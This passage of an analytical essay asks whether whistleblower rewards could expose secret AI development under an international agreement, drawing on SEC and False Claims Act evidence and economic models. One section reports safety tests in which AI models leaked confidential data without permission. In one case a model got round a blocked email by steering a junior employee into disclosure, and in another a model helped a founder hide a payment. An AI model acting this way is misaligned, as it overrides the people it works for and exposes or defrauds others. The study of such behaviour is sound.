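Compartmentalisation reduces the number of people who know enough to speak. If 287 people work on a project but only 20 can tell that it breaks the agreement, the chance that at least one speaks falls from 76% to 10% in the simple model.

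However, dividing AI research is difficult and slows progress. RAND notes that ideas for better algorithms are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so they are harder to secure than a finished model. Researchers also need to hear about each other's failed experiments to avoid repeating them. A government could accept slower progress in exchange for better secrecy, but that would give the verifier more time to detect the project.

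AI assistants may make secret projects harder to compartmentalise. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told Fortune (2026) that compartmentalisation "goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant has access to all of an agency's secrets. An engineer with such an assistant might learn the purpose of the whole project by asking an innocent question. An agency could restrict what each assistant can read, but that would make the assistants less useful.

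People can also reveal information without meaning to. Scher and Thiergart count unintentional leaks and interviews alongside whistleblowers as human sources, and Baker and colleagues think that staff who agreed to lie to an interviewer might struggle to do so convincingly. These sources don't depend on anyone wanting to report, so they are most valuable when staff are loyal to the project.

### How many people will an AI project need?

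The contributor lists come from a time when people did nearly all the work. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). In the same month Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

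These were mathematics projects whose answers a computer could check. Improving a frontier model also takes large experiments, which need a lot of hardware and sometimes fail for physical reasons. But AI systems already write most of the leading companies' code, and a secret project in a few years could plausibly have 20 researchers, while GPT-4 had hundreds. If each researcher had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a year, the chance of at least one report would be about 10%, compared with 0.5% for a project with a single researcher.

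Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI can do all the engineering, people will still be needed to lead the organisation, build and maintain the data centres, and perhaps oversee the AI systems. The people who work on or supply the hardware could then be the verifier's most likely source of a report. Suppose that 20 people know everything and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting, while 300 builders, technicians and suppliers know less and each have a 0.1% chance. The chance of at least one report is 33%, and most of it comes from the second group.

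Builders can be witnesses only if the project needs new hardware. A government that secretly ran AI systems as researchers in an existing data centre would need no builders, and the technicians there might notice nothing unusual, so there might be very few witnesses to reach. If the project did need new hardware, a programme that advertised only to human AI researchers would miss many of the witnesses.

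Scher thinks automation "cuts in both directions" for verification. It can help because people have fewer moral and legal objections to closely monitoring AI systems that do research than to monitoring human researchers. A verifier could record everything the AI systems do in a declared laboratory, which it could hardly do with human staff, but this would not help it find an undeclared one.

Each remaining human source may become more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will matter more because AI will make technical spying cheap and flood agencies with disinformation and noise. If anyone can fake a convincing satellite photograph or email, a verifier will want to question someone who has been inside the facility.

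Having fewer people around may also make violations easier to order. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people requested profitable misconduct from AI agents more readily than from other people, and the AI agents were more likely to comply. Purcell and colleagues tested whether outside observers could limit the damage in a game about reporting dice rolls, with money for a charity at stake, and they conclude that observers can. The risks in a dice game are tiny compared with those in a secret state laboratory, but the result is a reason to keep some people where they can see what AI systems are doing.

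### Could the AI systems report the project themselves?

If AI systems take over the work of human insiders, they could perhaps also do some of the reporting. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. People could skip or undo this training, but whoever did so would know about the violation and could report it.

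*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines an argument by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. Such an agent would refuse to start a training run above a legal limit, but wouldn't necessarily tell anyone about it. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) goes further and argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle, and that the digital environments they work in should allow it.

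The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* describes a hypothetical case inside an AI company. An AI agent improving some training code finds that an outside account can read unreleased models. It traces the change that gave the account access to its own user, who has also switched off the security alerts, and sends the evidence to the company's whistleblowing office without telling the user. The main argument for AI whistleblowing is that human staff may no longer understand automated research in enough detail to notice such things.

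Developers mostly tell their models not to blow the whistle on their own. OpenAI's rules forbid a model from acting on its own as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and give whistleblowing as an example. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Anthropic's model, Claude, to raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action alone. It explains that Claude often lacks context, can't always check what it reads, and may be the target of deception meant to provoke such action. The same mistake could also recur across many conversations.

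Anthropic observes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whom AI could make unnecessary. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks. Some secret projects could therefore lose Claude's help, although a government would presumably say that its own project was legitimate.

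In practice, today's models behave inconsistently. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, 20 times each, in a simulated AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company without permission in three runs, six models did so in one run each, and the other six never did. In total, this happened in 9 of 260 runs, or about 3.5%.

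In one earlier run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised the problem with its managers, who told it to drop the matter, and then tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, the model gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies so that it wouldn't look like whistleblowing. Lynch and colleagues count this as a failure because the model steered a person into disclosing something it had no permission to disclose. Someone who wanted AI systems to report violations might not call this a failure, but the employee would have borne the risk.

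The same researchers tested a scenario in which a company founder hides a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In one run GPT-5.5 helped him remove the payment from the records, and in another it used his laptop to warn the investors after he had told it to stop. *Why did my model do that* describes similarly varied behaviour when a model edits a funding pitch and discovers that the main client uses the company's product for mass surveillance. The model sometimes adds a warning to the email, sometimes refuses and sometimes just improves the text.

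These tests don't show how often a model would report if its developer had trained it to. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, and some models may have realised they were in a test. A more controlled experiment suggests that instructions can greatly increase reporting. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026), four models looked up simple facts on a simulated message board that contained messages for other AI systems. When a harmful message was in plain English, the models told their user about a message for another AI in 16 of 128 sessions. When one added sentence asked them to mention such messages, they did so in 127.

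The instruction had a weaker effect when the message was in a simple code, raising the reporting rate by an average of 53 to 55 percentage points. The effect varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Sol went from never reporting a coded message to always reporting it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, largely because its provider's filters stopped most of those sessions. Guey and colleagues tested whether models report to their own user, and in a secret AI project that user may be the person breaking the agreement.

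*AIs as Whistleblowers* acknowledges several problems with the idea. Poorly calibrated models could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, and a dishonest employee could plant evidence to get a colleague into trouble. A model that investigates its user may need private notes or hidden reasoning, which a badly behaved model could also use for planning. Companies have little reason to install a system that might report them, so the essay says regulation may be necessary. It also says ordinary monitoring might catch most of the same misconduct.

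A state project has an even stronger reason to refuse. Lawfare argues that once an intelligence agency gives an AI system sensitive access and room to act, it must check whether the system is doing the job the agency thinks it is doing. An agency that found a tendency to contact foreign verifiers would treat it as a security threat and try to remove it. The agency would also control the network, so a model that still tried to report might be unable to reach anyone outside.

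The independence problem is extreme for AI agents because copies of the same model share the same training. If one copy won't report a violation, the others probably won't either, so 10,000 AI agents would not be equivalent to 10,000 human insiders. A verifier that relied on AI whistleblowers would be relying mostly on whoever trained the model.

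## Do cash rewards bring in more and better reports?

The United States has paid people to report fraud for decades, so economists have been able to test whether rewards work. Rewards seem to bring in more reports of lawbreaking by companies, and the extra reports are not mostly junk. Almost none of this research covers violations by a government that wants to keep them secret.

### How the SEC pays for tips

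The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs the reward programme that Scher and others suggest copying for AI. Congress created it in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, a package of financial reforms. A successful case goes through these steps:

1. Someone sends the SEC original information about a violation of securities law. "Original" means that it comes from their own knowledge or analysis, and they have to send it before the SEC asks them about the subject.
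2. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous and still qualify for an award has to report through a lawyer, according to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip*. They have to tell the SEC who they are before it pays them.
3. Investigators use the information to open a case or to strengthen one they already have.
4. The case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC publishes a notice, and the whistleblower has 90 days to apply for an award.
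5. The SEC awards between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. If several people helped, they share this amount. The payments come from a fund that violators' penalties finance.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how officials choose the percentage. Whistleblowers normally get the full 30% if that would come to $5 million or less. For larger awards, the SEC pays more to people whose information was important, who helped the investigators, or who had first used their employer's reporting system. It pays less to people who waited too long to report or took part in the violation. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it.

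Giving participants in the wrongdoing smaller awards, rather than none, would suit efforts to detect secret AI projects, because the best witnesses have probably helped to break the agreement. Paying awards only from money already collected would be much less suitable. In September 2025, for example, the SEC approved an award for someone who had identified key witnesses and documents and saved its staff a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money in the case.

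The table shows awards over the last four fiscal years, which end on 30 September. The 2026 figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), and the earlier ones from *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026).

| Fiscal year | People who received awards | Total awards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
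| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards make up most of these totals. Wang calculated in August 2026 that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded so far that year, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, argues that small awards won't persuade senior executives to come forward. Someone deciding whether to report can't know how large their award would be, or whether they would get one.

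### Why "one in 530" is not a success rate

In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 people. That is about one person paid for every 530 tips, but this ratio is misleading as a success rate for tips and as evidence that the programme is a very inefficient way to find fraud.

Two people sent about 14,000 of the 2024 tips. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* points out that everyone else sent about 11,000, the same as in 2023. Leaving out those two people changes the ratio to about one in 230. The same pair sent around 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, so tips from everyone else rose to about 15,000. (The SEC also reports a total of 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals for 2025, Orrick (2026) notes, but that includes reports from outside the whistleblower programme.)

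The 2024 awards also went mostly to people who had sent their information long before, because an investigation, a settlement and an award decision can easily take several years. An accurate tip can earn nothing if, for example, the penalty is below $1 million, the company is bankrupt, or another person reported the same fraud first.

The SEC also has limited capacity. It brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), so it could not have acted on most of the 25,000 tips even if all of them had been true and useful.

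The ratio is better among people who applied for an award. In fiscal 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and issued final orders denying awards to 275, so about one in seven succeeded. That rate doesn't mean much either, because anyone can apply once the SEC announces a successful case. Some applicants had nothing to do with the case, and the SEC barred five people in 2025 for repeatedly making frivolous claims.

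An AI verifier would most want to know how many violations produce at least one useful tip. Nobody knows this even for securities fraud, because undiscovered frauds don't appear in the statistics. A programme that receives 500 useless tips for every good one could still be worth running if the verifier can pick out the good tip and it exposes a large hidden cluster.

### Lawsuits by whistleblowers, and payment before a conviction

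Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the federal government. Congress passed the law in 1863 to stop contractors from cheating the Union army. The whistleblower files the lawsuit in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it does and wins, the whistleblower gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone for a share of 25% to 30%. According to Edward Baker's *The Joker's Wild* (2026), the government has recovered more than $85 billion under the law since 1986.

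If the SEC ignores a tip, the whistleblower can do little, but a False Claims Act whistleblower can continue a case alone and put the evidence before a judge. An AI agreement could give whistleblowers a similar right to take their evidence to an independent tribunal when the officials who oversee the verifier would prefer to drop the matter. However, the American right works only because courts can force a company to hand over documents and money. The Justice Department can also ask a judge to dismiss a case that the whistleblower wants to continue.

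As it stands, the Act wouldn't cover most secret AI projects. A company that used its own money to train a forbidden model would not be defrauding the government unless it lied to a government customer about obeying the rules.

Both programmes make whistleblowers wait for their money. On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program that pays much sooner. A whistleblower receives $10,000 to $30,000 if the tip leads to criminal charges, and may get a larger reward later if the case produces big penalties or forfeited assets. The programme covers fraud in health care and in government benefits such as food assistance and student aid. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) excludes anyone who actively took part in the fraud.

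Edward Baker acknowledges that long delays are a problem for whistleblowers, who may lose their income while they wait. But he expects the new programme to be less effective and less transparent than the existing ones, and he warns that it could further erode the rule of law. He points out that the new programme largely duplicates the existing ones. The department already had a programme for corporate crime, including health care fraud, although it pays only after a court has made the company forfeit more than $1 million. The False Claims Act also covers some of the same fraud.

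The duplication seems a fairly weak objection for somebody who needs the money now. A more serious problem is that the government pays before the accusation is proved, so it will sometimes reward a tip about someone a jury later acquits. The sums are also small. A $30,000 reward might help an electrician a lot, but it is unlikely to tempt an AI researcher who would be giving up a salary many times larger.

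Early payment could still be useful in an AI agreement, because a tip might stop a dangerous training run without leading to a fine. For example, the verifier could pay a modest fixed sum once inspectors found an undeclared cluster, and settle any larger reward later.

### What happens when the law offers money

The SEC received about 3,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2012, its first full year of rewards, and many more in later years. That growth is only weak evidence that rewards bring in more tips, since the programme also became better known and easier to use. Studies give stronger evidence when they compare people who could earn a reward with similar people who couldn't.

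In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. The SEC's reward programme didn't exist yet, but health care employees could often sue for a reward under the False Claims Act, because the government pays so many medical bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and only 14% of those in industries where such lawsuits weren't available.

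That is a large difference, but health care was only a small part of the sample, and it differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. A nurse who sees a company endangering patients may have stronger moral reasons to speak up than an accountant who notices inflated sales. Rewards therefore probably don't explain the whole difference.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) isolates the effect better by using differences in how American appeals courts have interpreted the False Claims Act. Some rulings made it easier for whistleblowers in one part of the country to win a reward, while the law stayed the same elsewhere. When the financial incentives became stronger, people filed more lawsuits. The Justice Department also investigated the cases for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement.

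The last two results concern the quality of the additional reports. The department joined a larger share of the lawsuits when rewards were higher. It should have joined a smaller share if higher rewards had mainly attracted people with weak or invented cases. This suggests that some people with good evidence had been staying silent because reporting wasn't worth it. However, filing a lawsuit takes a lawyer and a lot of work, which discourages bad cases, so a free online form for AI tips might attract more bad reports.

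*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) examined what whistleblowers add once a case has begun. It matched government records of employee complaints with American enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012. It estimated that whistleblower involvement was associated with about $93 million more in penalties for the company, $57 million more for its employees, and 27 more months in prison for guilty executives. Regulators also started proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved.

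These figures may overstate what whistleblowers contribute, because the worst frauds probably attract more whistleblowers. Most of the cases also predate the SEC's rewards, so the study is evidence that inside information is useful, but not that rewards produce more of it.

Rewards can also prevent violations if managers expect their staff to report them. This effect is hard to measure for the Dodd-Frank Act because the law applied to nearly every listed company at once, soon after a financial crisis. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) used a comparison group of companies that already faced whistleblower lawsuits under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. The new rewards changed less for these companies. Relative to them, the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by between 12% and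 22%.

Researchers can't observe undetected fraud, so part of that fall could reflect better hiding. Leder-Luis avoided some of this problem in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* by measuring spending on particular treatments by Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. After four successful whistleblower lawsuits, spending on the treatments involved fell well below what he would otherwise have expected. Over five years, the savings were several times as large as the settlements. An average tip would have a smaller effect, since he studied only successful lawsuits, but the results suggest that counting only fines and settlements can miss most of the benefit.

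### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Economists' data on thousands of lawsuits contain little about why people reported. Beri and Baker tried to find out by studying 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. The researchers spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing, using interviews and reputable news coverage where they could.

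The figures are ranges where the evidence was incomplete. The lower number includes only cases where a feature was clearly present, and the higher number also includes the unclear cases.

| What Beri and Baker looked for | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| Financial motives | 27% |
| Retaliation of some kind | 57–67% |
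| Unfair dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to the whistleblower's career | 17–30% |
| Participation in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |

Moral motives were far more common than financial ones, but only four of the 30 people used an official procedure that could have paid them. Money may have been the only motive in one case, that of Harry Markopolos, an outside financial analyst who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. The 27% also includes people who expected a benefit from their own employer, such as an auditor who might earn a bonus for finding a problem.

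Potential whistleblowers feared retaliation in at least 43% of cases, faced social pressure to stay quiet in at least 47%, and doubted that anyone would act on their report in at least 40%. A reward might compensate for lost wages, but it doesn't make an office act on the reports it receives. Beri and Baker therefore recommend protection, anonymous reporting and enough staff to process tips, as well as payments.

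At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. That is fast enough for many frauds, which often last for years, but it could be far too slow for a five-week training run. The SEC cuts awards for delay, which gives people a reason to report quickly, and an AI programme could do the same. However, it should not penalise someone who spent months getting her family out of the country before reporting.

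Thirty cases can support only rough conclusions. Even in a random sample of all whistleblowers, finding financial motives in eight out of 30 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 44%. This sample was not random. It included only whistleblowers who became well known and eventually succeeded in exposing something, and nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. Only 13% sought anonymity, probably because people who stay anonymous rarely become famous.

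The most important omission from Beri and Baker's sample is people who knew about wrongdoing and kept quiet, because they are the people a reward is meant to reach. Beri and Baker recorded what they could about colleagues who didn't report, but had too little information to publish it separately. Their sample shows what motivated people who spoke up when money was rarely available, but not how many of the others would have done so for a million dollars.

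### Does money crowd out conscience?

Rotblat worried that people would report for the wrong reasons if an agreement paid them. Economists have a related concern that payment can weaken a person's moral motivation, which they call crowding out. An engineer who would report a secret project out of conscience might hesitate if her colleagues would think she had betrayed them for money. A small reward could also make reporting seem like a minor paid service rather than a duty.

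*The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) found some support for this by asking more than 2,000 American employees how they would respond to hypothetical misconduct at work. When the misconduct seemed seriously wrong, offering money added little and could even be counterproductive. Money mattered more when people felt less strongly about the misconduct. A small reward could be worse than none. But people often misjudge what they would do in a hypothetical situation, and the respondents didn't risk their jobs by answering.

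Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) put real money at stake in a laboratory experiment, *Motivating Whistleblowers*. Participants played members of a firm that could profit by breaking the rules at outsiders' expense, and employees could report it. Financial rewards made reporting significantly more likely, and they didn't substantially weaken the effect of expecting other people's approval or disapproval. Participants risked far less than real whistleblowers do, but the experiment measured what they did instead of what they said they would do.

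Other experiments have had mixed results. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, who concluded that rewards generally increase reporting but found conflicting evidence on whether they crowd out moral motives. Rewards could weaken some people's moral motives and still raise the total number of reports if they persuade more people to report than they put off.

Rewards may also help people who want to report for other reasons, by making the consequences easier to bear. Beri and Baker discuss interviews that Kesselheim and colleagues conducted in 2010 with 26 people who had sued pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act. All of them could have earned a share of the settlement, yet the motives they mentioned most were integrity, justice and altruism. People have an obvious incentive to describe themselves this way. But half of them also had stress-related health problems such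 as panic attacks and insomnia, so a large payment may have been fair compensation, whatever their reasons for suing.

Crowding out therefore seems like a reason to design rewards carefully rather than to avoid them. The SEC lets people use its whistleblower programme's extra confidentiality protections even if they don't want an award. An AI programme could also protect every whistleblower and let each one decide later whether to accept the money. It could describe part of the payment as compensation for lost earnings and the cost of moving abroad, which a principled researcher might find easier to accept than a bounty.

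Scher and colleagues are counting on insiders who fear superintelligence, and a safe reporting channel would probably help them more than a larger reward. Money is more likely to persuade people who don't share that fear, such as a chip broker or a manager who thinks the risk is exaggerated.

### What carries over when the violator is a state?

People sometimes report their own governments without being paid. In 43% of Beri and Baker's cases, the organisation was part of a government, and intelligence was the most common industry, accounting for a fifth of the sample. But most of these whistleblowers lived in the United States, where newspapers could publish what they revealed. Even so, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who both leaked classified American documents anonymously, were identified and went to prison. An engineer in a closed state would face at least as much danger and have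 fewer people to turn to.

The finding that rewards increase reporting is harder to apply to secret AI projects, because in all of the American studies the government offering the money also wanted to catch the violator. A simple calculation shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose a reward tripled each insider's chance of reporting. That is roughly the ratio between 41% and 14% in the study by Dyck and colleagues, although the study didn't measure individual chances. For 287 insiders at the highest of Grimes's rates, 245 reports per million people a year, the chance of at least one report in a year would rise from 7% to 19%. If harsh secrecy laws also cut each insider's chance to a tenth, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 2%, so protecting insiders from prison could increase reporting more than paying them.

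Deterrence might also work differently. A company's managers worry about fines, lawsuits and their own careers, while the leader of a powerful country can usually ignore all three. But that leader may fear that a rival will discover the project and respond by restarting its own AI development or attacking the data centre. A credible whistleblower programme could therefore discourage a secret state project even without fines. No one has tested this, and a government confident in its security services might not be discouraged at all.

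The evidence from American companies applies best to the private firms that a state project depends on. A salesman in Singapore who notices that a customer's address doesn't exist, or an engineer at a cooling company who gets an unusual order for a military base, may live under a government that would protect them. They have less reason to feel loyal to the project than its own staff do, and their employer may have assets that a court can reach. For them, reporting a secret state project could be fairly similar to reporting fraud, if they can recognise that something is wrong.

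## How large would a reward have to be, and who would pay it?

A reward has to make up for what an insider expects to lose by reporting. A salesman in Singapore might lose his job, while a researcher in a state laboratory might lose her career, her savings and her freedom. In a simple model, an insider reports if

*pR* + *M* > *qL*

*R* is the reward and *p* is the chance of receiving it. *M* is how much the insider would give up to do the right thing. *L* is the loss that retaliation would cause, and *q* is the chance of suffering it.

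Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that reporting will cost her $5 million in pay and shares. Her expected loss is $3 million. Doing the right thing is worth $1 million to her, so the expected reward must be at least $2 million. If she has only a 10% chance of receiving the money, the reward itself must be at least $20 million. A programme that paid 10% to 30% of the penalty, as the SEC does, would need a penalty of about $67 million to $200 million. Even the lower figure is more than twice the total of all American export penalties in a typical year.

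Nobody has measured these quantities for AI insiders, so the $20 million is an illustration. The model is more useful for comparing policies.

### Cheaper ways to persuade the same person

The table changes one part of the engineer's situation at a time. Expected spending is the chance of payment times the reward, plus any advance.

| Change | Reward needed | Expected spending per report |
|---|---|---|
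| None | $20 million | $2 million |
| Chance of retaliation falls from 60% to 40% | $10 million | $1 million |
| A new job abroad cuts her possible loss from $5 million to $3 million | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| Chance of payment rises from 10% to 40% | $5 million | $2 million |
| She gets $1 million at once and keeps it whatever happens | $10 million | $2 million |
| The reward arrives after five years, and she values money 10% less for each year she waits | $34 million | $3.4 million |

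Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation is the most cost-effective measure here. Cutting the chance of it to 40% saves $1 million per report, so the programme could spend almost that much per report on lawyers and safe channels and still save money.

A better chance of payment doesn't save money on average, because the programme pays smaller rewards more often. It would still help, since most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 5% chance of $20 million. For the same reason, the engineer would probably want more than $20 million if she had only a 10% chance of getting it. An advance also gives her some certainty, but the programme would lose that money whenever a tip was wrong. Before paying an advance, the programme should at least check that she works where she says she does.

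A verifier only has to persuade the insiders who are most willing to report. Someone who would give up more than $3 million to do the right thing would report without any reward, and a project with hundreds of staff may include a few such people. The project could respond by promising each staff member a $1 million loyalty bonus, which anyone caught reporting would lose. That would raise the reward our engineer needs by $6 million, but would cost a project of 287 people $287 million. A project of 20 people could do the same for $20 million, so the verifier's advantage shrinks as AI systems replace staff.

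The project could also hire fewer people. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, models an employer who may turn away a productive worker for fear that the worker will report them. This is a drawback of offering rewards in an ordinary business, but in a secret AI project it would slow the work, which the verifier wants. It would also leave fewer witnesses.

### How much do AI researchers stand to lose?

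Public evidence on AI researchers' pay is limited, but some researchers have a great deal to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract. Beri and Baker cite a 2025 claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If the engineer expected to lose $100 million instead of $5 million, the reward would have to be $590 million. Even if the reward were 30% of the penalty, the penalty would have to be almost $2 billion.

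Altman was describing a competitor's offers to a few people, so most researchers probably have much less at stake. An agreement that stopped frontier training would also make their skills less valuable to law-abiding companies, though a secret project might pay more to keep them loyal.

Other witnesses would need much smaller rewards. An electrician who faced a 60% chance of losing $200,000, and who would give up $50,000 to do the right thing, would need a reward of $700,000. In *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati recommends taking such differences into account. Givati points out that young employees of a start-up may need more than car workers about to retire, because they have more future earnings to lose. But paying an electrician less than a researcher for the same information could seem unfair. The programme could offer everyone the same basic reward and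 compensate people for losses they can document.

### What economic models recommend

*A theory of whistleblower rewards* (Givati, 2016) models how large a reward should be. In the model, an employer decides whether to break the law, and an employee decides whether to report it. Reporting harms the employee personally, and the employee can also make a false report, which sometimes succeeds. The government chooses the reward that is best for society.

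The larger the violator's gain is relative to the penalty, the larger the reward has to be. A company that would gain $50 million from a violation and faces a $200 million fine will obey the law only if it expects at least a 25% chance of paying the fine. If the fine is only $100 million, that chance has to be at least 50%, so more employees must be willing to report. A minor violation with a small fine can therefore require a larger reward than a serious one.

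By this reasoning, even certain exposure won't deter a government that values superintelligence more than anything the other parties could take from it. A reward might still help the verifier find the project in time to stop it.

The best reward also rises with how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting. But when that loss is very large, Givati finds that society should offer no reward and tolerate the violation, because exposing it would hurt the whistleblower too much. As the risk of false reports grows, the best reward likewise rises at first and then drops to zero. When that risk is small, rewards are better than hiring more investigators, who cost money whether or not they find anything.

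Beri and Baker use only the rising part of this result. They suggest giving AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless penalties are very large. The discussion paper *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* also recommends larger rewards when retaliation is severe, along with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports. Larger rewards seem right for an agreement meant to prevent human extinction, because the harm to one whistleblower, however serious, is small by comparison. But a verifier that tempts people into danger with these rewards has a strong obligation to protect them.

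Rewards also have an upper limit. Beri and Baker explain that a reward must be smaller than the penalty; otherwise, the violator and the whistleblower could break the law together and split the profit. A criminal group could buy 100 H100s for about $3 million, have a friend report the cluster, and share a $20 million reward. If losing the chips were the only penalty, they would make about $17 million. Rewards for small clusters therefore have to be modest, or the penalties have to include prison.

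Large outside rewards can also discourage people from raising problems with their employer. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), internal reporting first becomes more likely as the outside reward grows, then falls to zero. Losing internal reports would matter at a company that had exceeded a training limit by accident and would have corrected the mistake if told. It would matter less in a project that a state's leaders had ordered, because internal reports would achieve little there.

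### Why motives matter

*An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) shows that the best policy depends on why people report. It compares people who want to clear their conscience, benefit society, or hurt their employer. The model has no rewards, and a regulator chooses how often to follow up complaints and how heavily to punish violators. In the model, the harshest penalties are not generally best, and neither is routinely pursuing every complaint, even when investigations cost nothing.

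In the reporting condition, *M* can depend on what the verifier does. Suppose an engineer would give up $5 million to stop a dangerous project. If she thinks her tip has a 20% chance of stopping it, reporting is worth $1 million to her, as in the original example. If a faster and more determined verifier raises that chance to 60%, reporting is worth $3 million, enough to cover her entire expected loss even with no reward.

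Someone who mainly wants to clear their conscience may care less about the result and more about having a safe way to report. A person with a grudge might be attracted by heavy penalties, even when the violation is trivial. Most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had moral motives, so a reputation for acting on tips might bring in more reports than a bigger reward.

### Who pays when there is no fine?

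A treaty body often couldn't pay whistleblowers out of penalties the way the SEC does, because no court can force a powerful government to pay a fine. The money would then have to come from an international fund, a rival state or the accused government.

**An international fund** could collect money from every member before anyone reported a violation. With $200 million, it could pay ten rewards of $20 million. Insiders would have good reason to trust the fund if it already held the money and an independent panel decided who received it. They would have much less reason if the MIRI draft's Executive Council controlled it, since the United States or China could block a reward for exposing its own project. Collecting the money early also matters because large contributors might threaten to stop paying after an embarrassing case.

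A fund could offer the same terms for tips about every member, so it should be the least biased option. It would also be easier to defend against accusations of bribery, because the whistleblower's own government would have helped pay for it and agreed to its rules.

**A rival state** has the strongest motive to pay, and it can do so without asking a council, much as the CIA paid the Tinners for help against A.Q. Khan. But it won't pay for information about itself or its friends. It may also keep a tip secret to protect the source or to use in later negotiations, so the verifier might never hear about the violation.

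Money from a rival also looks most like payment for treason, which is the worry behind the MIRI draft's caution about rewards. An engineer might also see taking it as a betrayal, which could make *M* negative. If *M* is minus $1 million, the reward she needs rises from $20 million to $40 million.

**The accused government** would pay under Szilard's fictional scheme. This is the best answer to the charge of bribery, since a government can hardly call someone a traitor for accepting its own reward. The scheme could work well when a country's leaders want to catch a disobedient general or company. If the leaders ordered the violation themselves, few insiders would believe the promise, and the government might be using the offer to catch those who did.

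Governments could partly solve this by depositing the money when they joined. Each might place $200 million with a neutral bank and lose some of it whenever the panel confirmed that it had committed a violation. This would keep most of the political advantage of Szilard's scheme without relying on the violator to pay afterwards. The deposit would fund rewards for whistleblowers, but losing it would do little to deter a rich government. The panel would also need a way to decide cases when the accused government refused an inspection, perhaps by relying on satellite images and a second witness.

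### Rewards for Justice

The United States already offers public rewards for information about other governments' secret activities. The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme began under a 1984 law against terrorism. Its original purposes included preventing attacks as well as catching the people responsible, according to the department's *Rewards for Justice Program*.

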